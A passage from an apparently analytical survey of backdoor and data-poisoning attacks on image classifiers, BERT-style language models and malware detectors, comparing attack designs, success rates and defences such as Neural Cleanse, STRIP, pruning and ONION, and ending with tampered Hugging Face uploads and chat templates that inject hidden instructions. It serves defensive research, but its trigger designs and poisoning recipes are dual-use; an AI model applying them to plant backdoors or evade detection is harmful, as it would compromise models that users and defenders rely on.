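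It is also unclear how much of the transfer depends on similarity between classes. The independent patches used "randomly colored squares". If those were only black and white, the comparison is close to ideal, because the two attacks differ mainly in whether the codes match the classes' features. If the squares had many colours, the independent patches also shared fewer parts, which could itself reduce transfer. Shuffling the codes among the classes would separate the effect of class similarity from the effect of shared parts.

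### Marksman: choosing any class by controlling the training

A year before Schneider and colleagues released their attack, *Marksman Backdoor* described one that also lets the attacker choose any class for any image. It assumes much more access, because the attacker trains the model and then delivers it to the victim. The attacker trains a second network at the same time, called the trigger generator. It takes an image x and a desired class c, and produces a faint pattern g(c, x) to add to the image:

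T(c, x) = x + g(c, x)

The two networks have different objectives. In the formulas below, f is the classifier, L is its loss and y is the true label:

classifier: minimise Σ L(f(x), y) + α Σ L(f(T(c, x)), c)

generator: minimise Σ L(f(T(c, x)), c) − β‖g(c, x)‖

The classifier learns to give clean images their correct labels and triggered images the attacker's chosen labels. The generator learns trigger patterns that make this easy. The last term in its loss rewards larger patterns, so that they spread over the whole image, but a cap on the change to each pixel keeps them faint. The attacker only occasionally updates the triggers shown to the classifier, for example once per pass through the data, because the classifier would otherwise have to learn triggers that change at every step.

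The experiments covered four datasets, the largest being TinyImageNet with 200 classes. Each test image was tried with every label except the true one as the target. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), with the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points in brackets.

| Dataset | Marksman, 10% poisoned | One patch per class, 10% poisoned | One patch per class, 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
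| MNIST (digits) | 100% (0.6) | 29.8% (1.4) | 99.6% (2.2) |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 100% (0.5) | 48.7% (0.7) | 99.0% (5.8) |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 99.7% (1.0) | 37.6% (3.1) | 99.3% (5.1) |
| TinyImageNet | 99.9% (0.4) | 0.3% (0.2) | 95.1% (5.2) |

Marksman's ASR is also similar across classes, at 99.7% or higher for every class on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The ASR of Schneider and colleagues' shared codes varied much more across their 1,000 classes, but Marksman's attacker can adjust the triggers and the model to each other during training.

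The results for one patch per class in *Marksman Backdoor* are hard to reconcile with those of Schneider and colleagues, whose independent patches worked perfectly on 1,000 classes with 0.62% of the data poisoned. In *Marksman Backdoor*, the same basic idea failed on 200 classes with 10% poisoned. Differences in patch design or training length could explain this, especially since Schneider and colleagues saw independent patches go from useless to perfect quite suddenly. Either way, a low score for this baseline is weak evidence of the best an attacker could do with it.

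*Marksman Backdoor* also tests the attack without control over the classifier's training. The fixed generator produces poisoned images, and a new classifier is trained on them from scratch. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, the ASR was at least 99.1%, even when the new classifier had a different architecture from the original. Marksman therefore also works as a data-poisoning attack, at least for small sets of classes.

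Some of that success may not come from poisoning, since the paper suggests that the generator learns something close to adversarial examples. Testing the triggers on a clean classifier would show whether they work without poisoning, as it would for the malware triggers built from benign-looking features.

### Less visible triggers for every class

A grid of black and white squares is easy to notice in a photograph, and Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that fainter triggers need more poison. Lin and colleagues start from the same kind of code, with 50 bits instead of 30, but don't display it. They treat each class as a point in a graph and link two classes if their codes differ in fewer than five bits. The link is stronger when the codes are closer:

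link weight = 0.1^(d/5)

Here d is the number of bits that differ. The weight is 1 for identical codes and 0.16 for codes that differ in four bits. A graph convolutional network, which mixes information between linked points, then produces one noise pattern for each class. The attacker trains the network so that the patterns stay below a set level of visibility and make a clean, publicly available ResNet-18 output the desired classes.

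On ImageNet-1K, the attack's ASR was 72.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.16%, 85.8% at 0.39% and 93.8% at 0.62%. Elsewhere, the paper reports an ASR of 91.3% at the 0.62% rate. The abstract gives an ASR of "up to 91.3%" at poisoning rates "as low as 0.16%", but the detailed results don't pair those two figures.

Lin and colleagues compare their attack with the blended trigger of Schneider and colleagues, which had an ASR of 0.4% at the lowest poisoning rate. The visible patch reached 80.1% at almost the same rate, so the new attack gains invisibility but does not improve on the best earlier ASR. Its standard trigger is much less visible than the blended one, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels compared with about 19, where higher values mean a smaller change to the image.

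They also report results for each class, apparently at the 0.62% rate. The ASR was below 50% for 45 of the 1,000 classes and at least 90% for 814, so label coverage was about 81%. UOR-G, the strongest text attack overall, covered nine of 14 labels on the largest task that Du and colleagues tested with BERT.

Two of the experiments bear on transfer between classes. When Lin and colleagues removed all links from the graph, the ASR of the standard trigger fell from 91.3% to 15.1%. For a more visible trigger, at 26 decibels, the ASR fell only from 93.1% to 83.9%. Linking similar classes therefore seems to matter most when each trigger is too weak for the model to learn on its own. Adding too many links also lowered the standard trigger's ASR, which fell to 77.6% when the links joined classes that differed in up to about ten bits.

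The other experiment used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. At a poisoning rate of 0.16%, or about eight images per class, the ASR was only 23.3%. On ImageNet-1K, eight images per class gave 93.8%. Lin and colleagues explain that ten classes are too few to reinforce each other. The much smaller CIFAR-10 images also leave less room for a trigger, but the result fits the idea that a shared code becomes more efficient as the number of classes grows.

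The attack transfers unevenly to other networks. On ResNet-50, a larger network from the same family as the surrogate, ASR was slightly higher than on ResNet-18 at the lowest poisoning rate. On a vision transformer, which processes images differently, ASR was 5.1% at a poisoning rate of 0.16% and 75.4% at 0.62%. Since the triggers are designed to fool a clean ResNet-18, some of the success on ResNets could again come from adversarial effects. On the transformer, the steep rise with the poisoning rate suggests that most of the success comes from the poisoning.

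#### A guarantee that does not match the measurements

Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the attack's success. Let v be the average shift that the trigger for class y causes in the network's final vector, and let w_y and w_k be the weights for class y and a competing class k. The shift changes the difference between their scores by

Δ_k = (w_y − w_k)·v

They define the trigger separability index (TSI) as the mean of Δ_k over all competing classes divided by its standard deviation. Under certain assumptions about the distribution of Δ_k, they derive

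ASR ≥ 1 − (K − 1) × exp(−TSI²/2)

With 1,000 classes and the reported TSI of 6.19 for the standard trigger, this guarantees an ASR above 99.99%. The measured ASR was 91.3%, so at least one assumption must be false.

The most likely problem is that Δ_k describes only the shift, not the image's scores before the trigger is added. A clear photograph of a dog has a much higher score for "dog" than for "teapot". The teapot trigger works only if the shift exceeds that lead, and the lead varies from image to image. TSI may still be a useful rough measure, but it doesn't always rank triggers correctly. One setting with a TSI of 4.27 had an ASR of 62.6%, while another with a TSI of 3.42 reached 77.6%.

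#### Separate regions and unchanged labels

*SFIBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the image into blocks and gives each class's trigger its own combination of a block and a colour channel (red, green or blue). The triggers should interfere less with one another because no two occupy the same place in the same channel. The attacker adds each trigger by slightly altering the block's frequency content, which is harder to see than changing pixels directly.

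This design returns to one trigger per class, so space in the image limits the number of classes. Each block also needs empty space around it, in case the victim shifts or crops images during training. With three channels, 1,000 classes require about 333 blocks. In an image 224 pixels wide, the usual size for ImageNet, each block could be at most five pixels across. Using thirty squares shared by all classes avoids this problem.

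All the attacks described so far that poison every class use false labels, which a person checking the dataset could notice. In *FFCBA*, a companion paper, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) attempt the clean-label version, which is much harder because the model can learn to recognise a correctly labelled image without using the trigger. When they extended two strong single-class clean-label attacks to many classes, the average ASRs were 11.1% and 15.3%.

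Their solution is a generator that adds features of the image's own class, strong enough to obscure the natural ones. One version trains the generator on each class separately and works best when the attacker knows what type of network the victim uses. The other also trains on images from outside the class, which should help the triggers transfer to unknown networks. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) takes a related approach, in which the attacker trains a clean classifier and uses it to compute the trigger, a small change that moves each image towards the target class. The trigger can be used with true or false labels.

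### Many target classes without a free choice

An attack can have hundreds of target classes without letting the attacker choose the target for a particular image. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors with a single trigger whose effect depends on the image's true class. An early example is the digit backdoor that made a classifier label every triggered 3 as a 4 and every triggered 4 as a 5. In the general version, the attacker sorts the true classes into X groups and assigns one target class to each group.

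Suppose the attacker assigns cats and dogs to "truck". The classifier then labels a cat image containing the trigger as a truck, but the attacker cannot make it label that image as a ship. With 200 classes, there are 39,800 ordered pairs of a true class and a different target class. This kind of backdoor can reach at most 200 of them, because each true class has only one target, while a class-universal backdoor aims to reach them all.

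The model must also recognise the true class to give the attacker's intended answer, which makes the backdoor harder to learn. On CIFAR-10 with 0.2% of the data poisoned, an ordinary backdoor with one target class had an attack success rate (ASR) of 87.8%. The ASR fell to 50.7% with five target classes and 43.8% with ten.

Wang, Tian and colleagues improve these results by using a surrogate model to group classes with similar features, so that the poisoned model can treat each group as a unit. They then choose targets to make the total distance between groups and targets as large as possible, because features shared with the target would interfere with learning. For example, they would assign cats and dogs to "truck" rather than "bird". On average, choosing groups and targets this way raised the ASR by 6.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 16.4 on CIFAR-100 and 14.1 on TinyImageNet. The attack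 by Schneider and colleagues also benefits from similarity between classes, but among the targets rather than the source classes.

### Comparing text, malware and images

The table compares the main groups of attacks by the access they require, the stage at which the attacker chooses the target class, and the resources needed for each additional class.

| Attack | Access | When the target class is fixed | Cost of a further class |
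|---|---|---|---|
| Text: NeuBA, POR and UOR | Supplies the weights without knowing the task | During the victim's fine-tuning, outside the attacker's control | At least one more trigger, which may land on a label already covered |
| Malware: triggers for "benign" | Usually submits training files and cannot set their labels | Before training | None to add in a two-class detector; untested for families |
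| Images: Marksman | Trains the model and knows every class | When the attacker uses the backdoor | No separate trigger to design, because one generator serves every class |
| Images: shared codes, visible or faint | Alters training images and labels, and knows every class | When the attacker uses the backdoor | About two to eight poisoned images, fewer if other classes help |
| Images: all-to-X | Alters training images and labels, and knows every class | Before training, separately for each true class | A harder backdoor to learn, so a lower ASR at the same poisoning rate |

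The most important difference is what the attacker knows about the labels. Someone who publishes a backdoored BERT ties each trigger to a vector, and learns which label the trigger produces only after someone else fine-tunes the model. In the image experiments, the attacker has the full list of classes, with examples of each, and can assign every class a code before training. The image attacks are therefore easier in this respect, and their much larger number of classes doesn't mean that image models are inherently easier to control.

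The second difference is that the text attacks need at least one trigger for each label, whereas Schneider and colleagues combine 30 squares into a different pattern for almost every class.

POR-2 comes close to this idea. It gives each vector a code of plus and minus signs, but each vector has its own unrelated trigger word. If each word controlled one sign instead, ten words could in principle produce 1,024 vectors. This would be one form of the trigger combinations that Zhang and colleagues proposed as future work in their NeuBA paper.

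Combining triggers would remove the limit on the number of vectors, but the attacker still wouldn't know which label each vector produces. Many of the 1,024 vectors could produce the same few labels, and the attacker would have to query the finished system to find the useful ones. Shared codes for images avoid this search because they are based on the features of the actual classes.

The image method could in principle work on text too. A data poisoner who can read the labels in a text dataset could give each label a code and represent the bits with words. The attack of Lin and colleagues performed poorly with ten classes, so the benefit might be small for the tasks in the text experiments, which have between two and 14 labels. A dataset that sorts products or documents into thousands of categories would be a better target. Schneider and colleagues poisoned only models trained from scratch,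 so their results don't show how well their attack works when a victim fine-tunes a large pretrained model on poisoned data.

With shared codes and two poisoned files per family, an attacker would need 800 files to cover 400 malware families, instead of the 40,000 estimated earlier. That is optimistic, because a malware attacker usually can't add a patch to any program and relabel it, as an image attacker can with pictures. The clean-label results on images suggest that being unable to change the labels would be a serious obstacle by itself.

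### Which attack came first

Schneider and colleagues, who published at ICLR in 2024, say they built their own baselines because they were the first to study many-to-many (class-universal) backdoors. As a general claim, this is wrong, because *Marksman Backdoor*, published at NeurIPS in 2022, explicitly states the same goal: f(T(c, x)) = c for every class c and every image x.

Later in their paper, Schneider and colleagues limit the claim to data poisoning. This version is easier to defend, because the attacker controls training in Marksman's main attack. But *Marksman Backdoor* also reports the test in which new classifiers were trained from scratch on poisoned images, and every class was a possible target there too. It also compares its attack with using one patch per class, which is very similar to the independent patches that Schneider and colleagues built because they believed no baseline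 existed.

The text attacks weaken the general claim in a different way. NeuBA and POR, both from 2021, each plant several triggers that work on almost any input and can lead to different labels. On tasks with few labels, the triggers can together reach every label. Whether this counts as many-to-many depends on whether the attacker must be able to choose the labels in advance. The malware attacks don't weaken the claim, since even the attack in the 2023 paper with "universal backdoor attack" in its title pushes files towards a single chosen label.

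Schneider and colleagues do not cite Marksman, NeuBA, POR, UOR or any of the malware papers, probably because the fields use different terms. *Marksman Backdoor* uses the terms "arbitrary target class" and "payload", the text papers use "task-agnostic", and Yin and colleagues use "full-target". A search for one term can easily miss papers that use the others.

The work of Schneider and colleagues does seem new in its scale and its explanation. *Marksman Backdoor* covered up to 200 classes and poisoned at least 5% of the data, while Schneider and colleagues covered 1,000 classes by poisoning 0.16%. They also appear to be the first to define inter-class poison transferability and measure it directly, which has no equivalent in the earlier attacks described here.

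Later papers have continued to claim narrow firsts. In April 2025, Yin and colleagues called SFIBA the first invisible attack on all classes that needs access only to the training data. They discounted the attack by Schneider and colleagues because, they said, it requires precise knowledge of the victim's model, but Schneider and colleagues assume only a public surrogate. A year later, Lin and colleagues said their own invisible attack filled the same gap. They don't cite SFIBA, and they compare their attack mainly with a blended trigger from 2023, so it is unclear whether their triggers work better than earlier invisible ones.

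## Tests of detection and removal

Many defences look for one class that the model treats differently from the rest. This comparison fails if every class has a trigger, because no class stands out, even though the attacker controls more of the model. Researchers have tested defences on image classifiers, language models and malware detectors, but the teams that designed the attacks ran almost all of the tests. Those teams had little reason to keep adjusting a defence until it worked, so their reports of failed defences are weaker evidence than their reports of successful ones.

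### Looking for the odd class out

Neural Cleanse, a defence from 2019, relies on the idea that a backdoor gives the model a shortcut to its target class. Making a model call a photograph of a dog a teapot normally takes a large change to the image, but a small patch is enough if the model has a backdoor towards "teapot". The defender has the model and some clean images but has never seen the trigger, and proceeds as follows:

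1. Choose a class and search for a pattern that sends images of all other classes to it. The search adjusts a mask m, which sets how strongly to overwrite each pixel, and a pattern Δ, which supplies the new values. Each image x becomes (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. A penalty on the size of m favours small patterns.
2. Repeat the search for every class and record the size of each mask.
3. Run an outlier test on the sizes. A class with an unusually small mask is the suspected target.
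4. To remove the backdoor, add the recovered pattern to clean images, keep their correct labels and fine-tune the model on them.

Suppose a ten-class model has a backdoor towards one class. Neural Cleanse might find masks of about 100 pixels for nine classes and 15 pixels for the target. If the attacker has planted triggers for all ten classes, every mask might cover about 15 pixels, so the outlier test would flag nothing. A clean model would need larger masks, but the defender would need a comparable clean model to know that, and Neural Cleanse compares classes only within the suspect model.

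SPECTRE filters the training data, but it removes examples from only one class. Schneider and colleagues calculate that it could therefore remove at most 0.1% of their poisoned ImageNet images.

Neural Cleanse also struggles when there are only two classes, because its outlier test needs more than two values. Yang and colleagues consulted its designers and adapted it to their Android detector. In clean models, adding 21 features was enough to make more than 99% of malware look benign. In models with a selective backdoor, which hides only one malware family, the same result took between 20 and 28 features. Making benign apps look like malware took only six to eight features in either kind of model, so the class with the smaller pattern was one that the attacker had never targeted. Clean detectors evidently have shortcuts too, as the experiments with universal perturbations also showed.

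### Removing backdoors from image classifiers

Schneider and colleagues tested four defences against their visible patch triggers: Neural Cleanse, plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation (NAD). They gave each defence about 12,800 clean images, or 1% of the clean dataset, and stopped it if clean accuracy fell by more than two points. Fine-pruning removes filters that stay inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and then trains the suspect model to match the copy's intermediate outputs. The table gives the ASR after each defence, in percent.

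| Poisoned images | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 80.1 | 70.3 | 73.5 | 70.1 | 73.9 |
| 5,000 | 95.5 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| 8,000 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 95.4 | 95.3 |

No defence lowered the ASR by more than 10 points, and with three more poisoned images per class, the largest drop was one point. Neural Cleanse lowered the ASR most against the weakest backdoor, but only by 0.2 points more than plain fine-tuning, so the pattern it recovered apparently added almost nothing. There was no sign that unlearning one class's trigger weakened the others, though in principle it could have, because the classes share the same squares. However, Neural Cleanse may not have recovered a real trigger to unlearn.

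The fine-pruning test gives little evidence about pruning. The usual rate of 10% reduced clean accuracy too much, so Schneider and colleagues pruned only 0.1% of the last convolutional layer. That layer has 512 filters in a standard ResNet-18. If the rate counts filters, 0.1% is about half a filter, and the defence was little more than fine-tuning.

It is also doubtful that the backdoor survived because it covers every class. Independent patches, which share nothing between classes, lost at most two points when the attacker poisoned 8,000 images. Schneider and colleagues note that earlier work had found backdoors in ImageNet models hard to remove. They took their defence settings from that work, which had optimised them against an ordinary BadNets patch. They also searched for better settings for fine-tuning and fine-pruning but found no significant improvement, so poor tuning is a less likely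 explanation for those two defences. The two-point limit on accuracy loss also matters, because the defences removed more of the backdoor when the defender accepted a larger loss.

The defender needed about 40% of the clean dataset, or 512,466 images, to remove the backdoor completely by fine-tuning. That figure is for the model with 2,000 poisoned images, the easiest of the three to repair, and it means checking about 256 images for each one the attacker altered. A defender with that many verified images could instead train a new model on them and avoid the poison. Schneider and colleagues give no comparable figure for a backdoor with one target class, so the 40% doesn't show how much harder the extra classes make removal.

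### Detecting triggered images

Some defences examine individual inputs and don't need one class to stand out. STRIP blends a suspect image with many clean ones and checks whether the model keeps giving the same label. A strong trigger should still work after the blending, whichever class it targets.

Researchers usually summarise such a detector's performance by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen triggered input a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Against the attack by Schneider and colleagues, STRIP had an AUC of 0.879 for the patch trigger and 0.687 for the fainter blended trigger.

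An AUC of 0.879 may not be enough to clean a large dataset. If the defender accepts false alarms on 10% of clean images, STRIP misses 39% of patch triggers and 68% of blended ones. On ImageNet-1K, the defender would discard about 128,000 clean images. If the attacker had poisoned 8,000 images and the same miss rates held, about 3,100 images with patch triggers or 5,400 with blended triggers would remain. Without a defence, 2,000 images with patches or 5,000 with blended triggers were enough for the attack to work most of the time.

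Lin and colleagues ran similar tests on their faint triggers, with the same 1% of clean data and two-point limit on lost accuracy. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD reduced the ASR by between 3.6 and 7.8 points. With eight poisoned images per class, the ASR fell by at least 3.6 points, compared with at most 0.4 for the visible patches. Faint triggers therefore seem slightly easier to weaken, though their ASR stayed at 84% or higher.

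They also tried three detectors that examine individual inputs. STRIP had an AUC between 0.31 and 0.42, and SCALE-UP about 0.45. IBD-PSC had 0.27 at the lowest poisoning rate but 0.75 and 0.65 at the higher ones. Lin and colleagues overstate their result when they call the attack undetectable at the lowest rate. An AUC of 0.27 means that IBD-PSC usually ranks clean images as more suspicious than triggered ones, so reversing its scores would give 0.73. However, a defender would have to know when to reverse them, because doing so at the higher poisoning rates would make the detector worse than guessing. STRIP may score low because blending probably destroys a faint noise pattern more easily than a patch.

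Two other detectors examine the whole model. BARBIE counts violations of limits derived from clean models, and Lin and colleagues treat five violations as the sign of a backdoor. Their three poisoned models had two, three and four violations. The model with four only narrowly avoided detection, and the limits came from only a few clean models. MM-BD, which looks for a class with an unusually large margin over the others, gave p-values between 0.075 and 0.129, above its threshold of 0.05, so it flagged none of the models. The p-value rose with the amount of poison, so the most heavily poisoned model looked the least suspicious. This may be because stronger triggers for every class made the classes look more alike.

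Schneider and colleagues called for defences against attacks that target many classes, and Lin and colleagues still describe existing defences as not optimised for such attacks. One possible approach is to compare the suspect model's mask sizes with those of a clean model trained on similar data, instead of comparing classes with each other.

### Pruning and resetting language models

Zhang and colleagues tested three defences against their own attack, NeuBA, and found one that often worked. The table gives the ASR towards each label for BERT, in percent. "Resetting" means giving the pooler, a small layer between the transformer and the user's classifier, new random weights before fine-tuning.

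| Defence | Positive | Negative | Toxic | Not toxic | Spam | Not spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 93.0 | 99.9 | 91.9 | 99.2 | 92.5 |
| Resetting | 58.0 | 7.2 | 26.6 | 75.9 | 26.7 | 1.9 |
| NAD | 100.0 | 99.7 | 10.7 | 62.6 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Fine-pruning | 8.7 | 12.5 | 9.3 | 44.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Fine-pruning removed most of the backdoor, except for the "not toxic" class, where the attack success rate (ASR) was still 44.6%. It lowered the clean score by at most 1.2 points. Some of the remaining "successes" are ordinary mistakes, since the pruned model misclassified 8% of clean film reviews. Pruning was less reliable on VGGNet, an image network, where it left an ASR of 82.1% towards one class of household waste and lowered accuracy in telling cats from dogs by about five points.

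These results probably overstate how well the defence works. Zhang and colleagues tried pruning between 10% and 60% of the neurons and, for each dataset, chose the share that resisted NeuBA while keeping clean performance. A real defender doesn't know the trigger and so can't measure the ASR. The best available rule would be to prune as much as clean accuracy allows.

Du and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about their attack, UOR. They reset BERT's last layer, its pooler or both, and in a separate test pruned between 20% and 99% of the neurons. They report that neither method worked, and suggest that the lower layers had already tied each trigger to a distinctive representation. Changing the upper layers moves that representation, so the trigger may produce a different label, but texts containing the same trigger still have similar representations. This would do little to hinder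 an attacker who discovers the labels by querying the finished system.

This fits evidence from a similar backdoor in BERT, where attention to the trigger was unusually high from the seventh of twelve layers onwards. But it can't fully explain the NeuBA results. If resetting only reassigned labels, each trigger would still reliably produce some label. In a two-class task, at least one label would then have an ASR near 100% in every run, and the average ASRs for the two labels would add up to about 100% or more. After resetting, they add up to 103% for toxic posts, but only 65% for film reviews and 29% for spam. Resetting must have weakened the triggers themselves in the film review and spam tasks.

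The pruning results may disagree because the two teams pruned in different places. Zhang and colleagues measured activity in BERT's attention and feed-forward layers, while Du and colleagues attribute their result to changes in the higher layers that leave earlier connections intact. The results may also differ because UOR is the stronger backdoor. Testing both attacks with the same pruning procedure would settle this.

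### Filtering out suspicious words

Another option is to clean the input instead of changing the model. ONION deletes words that make a sentence look unnatural. It finds them by measuring how far the sentence's perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts the text) falls when each word is removed. A rare symbol in the middle of a film review should be easy to catch.

Du and colleagues set ONION to delete every word that raised perplexity at all. On SST-2 film reviews, this lowered the L-ASR (average ASR across labels) of UOR-G, which searches for its trigger words, from 100% to 94.36%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.97% to 78.33%, presumably because the filter also deleted words that carried the reviewer's opinion. On a collection of forum posts, the filter lowered accuracy by less than one point, and the L-ASR was still 98.08%.

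Du and colleagues suggest that ONION failed because they inserted three copies of the trigger. Deleting one copy leaves two, so perplexity barely falls. This can't be the whole explanation, since plain UOR also inserted three copies and its L-ASR on SST-2 fell from 100% to 66.25%. The searched words may work even when only one copy survives, or they may look less odd than the hand-picked ones.

The filter also makes ASR harder to interpret. NeuBA's L-ASR on SST-2 rose from 7.01% to 16.47% with the filter. Deleting words is unlikely to have strengthened the trigger, so the increase probably reflects extra mistakes the model makes when words are missing from a review. Such mistakes can't explain a score as high as UOR-G's 94.36%, but much of a lower score under ONION may come from them.

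### Malware detectors and the price of universality

Yang and colleagues used a detector called MNTD to test whether a universal backdoor is easier to detect than their selective attack, Jigsaw Puzzle. The defender trains 2,304 clean models and 2,304 with random backdoors, sends all of them the same queries, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs. MNTD can also adjust the queries to make the difference clearer.

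The table compares a universal backdoor with three selective ones. Its MNTD figures are for adjusted queries. Without adjustment, MNTD had an AUC of 0.836 on the universal backdoor and at most 0.557 on the selective ones.

| Backdoor | Other malware it hides | STRIP, AUC | MNTD, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Nearly all | 0.801 | 0.960 |
| Selective, Mobisec | 23.4% | 0.486 | 0.518 |
| Selective, Leadbolt | 8.7% | 0.396 | 0.545 |
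| Selective, Tencentprotect | 50.0% | 0.472 | 0.533 |

Given one clean model and one with a universal backdoor, MNTD would rank the backdoored model as more suspicious 96% of the time, but it would do little better than chance if the backdoor were selective. In a separate test, it had an AUC of 0.919 against the older universal attack by Severi and others on Windows malware. An attacker who wants to hide all malware therefore seems to face a much higher risk of detection than one who uses a selective backdoor.

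The comparison probably exaggerates how much easier the universal backdoor is to detect, because MNTD was trained on triggers made from the same kind of features as the universal trigger, those typical of benign apps. For Jigsaw Puzzle, it was trained on triggers chosen at random from all 10,000 features. MNTD had a similar advantage in the test against the Windows attack, where its training triggers came from the 35 features an attacker could modify.

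The selective backdoors also give some reason to doubt that reach alone explains the result. Tencentprotect's trigger hides half of all other malware, yet MNTD detected it no better than Leadbolt's, which hides less than a tenth. A trigger for the Cussul family hides two-thirds of other malware and also went undetected. If wider reach made a backdoor easier to detect, these two should have been easier to find.

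In a later test with working apps, Yang and colleagues gave MNTD more information by revealing the exact 2,171 features for which they could find suitable code. Its AUC still stayed between 0.476 and 0.515. But that list is a much weaker hint than the one MNTD had for the universal trigger. Isolating the effect of universality would require testing MNTD on a universal trigger made of unpredictable features.

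STRIP's AUC of 0.801 on the universal backdoor also overstates how useful it would be to a vendor that can't tolerate many false alarms. When STRIP wrongly rejected 15% of clean apps, it missed 33.5% of triggered apps for the universal backdoor and about 90% for the selective ones. When it wrongly rejected only 3%, it missed about 97% for both.

Activation Clustering, which looks for a separate group of poisoned examples within each class, did no better. It flagged the malware class in every model, although the attacker had poisoned no malware. Its cluster-size rule also flagged the benign class in two of three clean models and two of three poisoned ones.

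In these experiments, Yang and colleagues used all four methods only to detect backdoors. They did not test whether pruning or fine-tuning the malware detector could remove one. They suggest scanning for a backdoor in each malware family separately, but an attacker could respond by splitting a family into smaller groups with different triggers. They also propose removing features specific to one family, which would make a selective trigger harder to build.

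### Detection without assumptions about the attacker

MNTD did well when the defender had a good idea of which features the trigger would use, and poorly otherwise. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that a detector needs some knowledge of this kind.

In this setting, a detector receives a trained model and some clean examples, and must decide whether the training data contained poison. Clean and poisoned cases are equally likely, so guessing gives an error rate of 50%. The detector must keep its error rate at or below α for every possible pair of clean and poison distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no possible example in common.

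To find a limit, Pichler and colleagues consider an easier task, in which the detector sees the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean data. Whatever is impossible for this detector is also impossible for one that sees only the model. If S is the number of distinct examples that could occur, the number of training examples N must satisfy

N ≥ ½ log 2α + √( ¼ (log 2α)² + (βS − 1) log(1/(2α)) )

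If S is infinite and β is above zero, no finite N is enough, and for any detector there is some attack against which it does no better than guessing.

To see where the square root comes from, suppose clean examples are drawn evenly from S possibilities, and the attacker secretly picks a tenth of these and draws all the poison from them. Each poisoned example looks ordinary on its own, so the defender can notice only that examples repeat too often. Repeats become common after roughly √(S/10) examples, for the same reason that a small group of people often includes two with the same birthday.

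With 1,000 possible examples, β = 0.1 and an allowed error of 10%, the formula requires at least 12 training examples. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible examples, and the required number of training examples has more than 900 digits. Pichler and colleagues conclude that universal detection, which works against any attacker, is feasible only for the smallest tables of data.

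The proof concerns only the worst case, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors can work in specific scenarios. Their definition of a backdoor also covers any sufficiently different training data, even if the data give the attacker no working trigger. In the repeated-examples case, for instance, the attacker gains no control over any label. A real attacker needs a pattern that reliably changes the model's answer, which narrows what the defender has to look for.

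The limit also disappears when β is zero, which means no poisoned example could occur in clean data. A photograph with a random grid of 30 black and white squares in its corner comes close to this case. But the easier task requires the defender to know exactly which images can occur naturally, which no real defender does.

The formal model covers attackers who poison data for an ordinary training procedure, but not those who set a model's weights directly. It also does not cover removal, and a defender can prune or fine-tune a model without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. The formula does not include the number of target classes, so the proof gives no reason to expect class-universal backdoors to be harder to detect than ordinary ones.

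Pichler and colleagues also criticise almost all studies for testing defences only on backdoored models and not reporting how often they raise false alarms on clean ones. Yang and colleagues did include 256 clean models in their MNTD tests. False alarms matter because most models a defender checks are probably clean. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, a detector that caught every backdoored model but also flagged 10% of clean ones would raise about ten false alarms for each real backdoor.

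## Evidence on whether attackers can get the access they need

In the experiments above, the researchers gave themselves the access that each attack requires. A real attacker would have to persuade a victim to use a tampered model, or get examples into a dataset collected from the web or files into a malware detector's training set. Researchers have shown that outsiders can publish tampered models and could have altered large web datasets for little money. Evidence that criminals have used this access to plant hidden behaviour in a model is much harder to find.

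### Tampered models on public repositories

Anybody can publish a model on Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing models. Shen and colleagues published one of their backdoored language models there and reported it, and they say the company confirmed the threat. Zhang and colleagues uploaded the public copy of NeuBA that Shen and colleagues later tested. The site has therefore hosted at least two models with task-agnostic backdoors, but researchers uploaded both as demonstrations.

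Uploading a backdoored model is easier than getting people to use it. A company that wants BERT can download Google's own copy, so the attacker has to offer something different or pass the model off as somebody else's. Shen and colleagues suggest offering a model trained for a special field, such as biomedicine, or one with the newest architecture. A specialised model would also give the attacker an innocent explanation for why its weights differ from the original's.

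Impersonation can attract a lot of attention. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reported a fake copy of an OpenAI model, found in May 2026, with a description almost identical to the original's. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the fake topped the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated that number. In October, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) described fake copies of the language model Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency. One of the most popular contained no neural network, so popularity is poor evidence that anyone has checked a model.

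These uploads were ordinary malware. The fake OpenAI model came with a script that installed a data-stealing program. In another case, which PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face* dates to February 2025, ReversingLabs found two models whose files ran harmful code when a program loaded them. Pickle, a common format for saving models, makes this possible because it can hold commands as well as data. News reports often call such files "backdoored" because the code can give an attacker control of the user's computer, but the harm comes from that code and doesn't depend on the model's answers.

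Chat templates come closer to a backdoor in the sense used here. A chat template is a small program stored with a language model that formats the conversation into the model's input. Pillar Security (2025) demonstrated a template that adds hidden instructions only when the user's message meets a condition. The company reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models, and says neither classed it as a vulnerability in its own platform.

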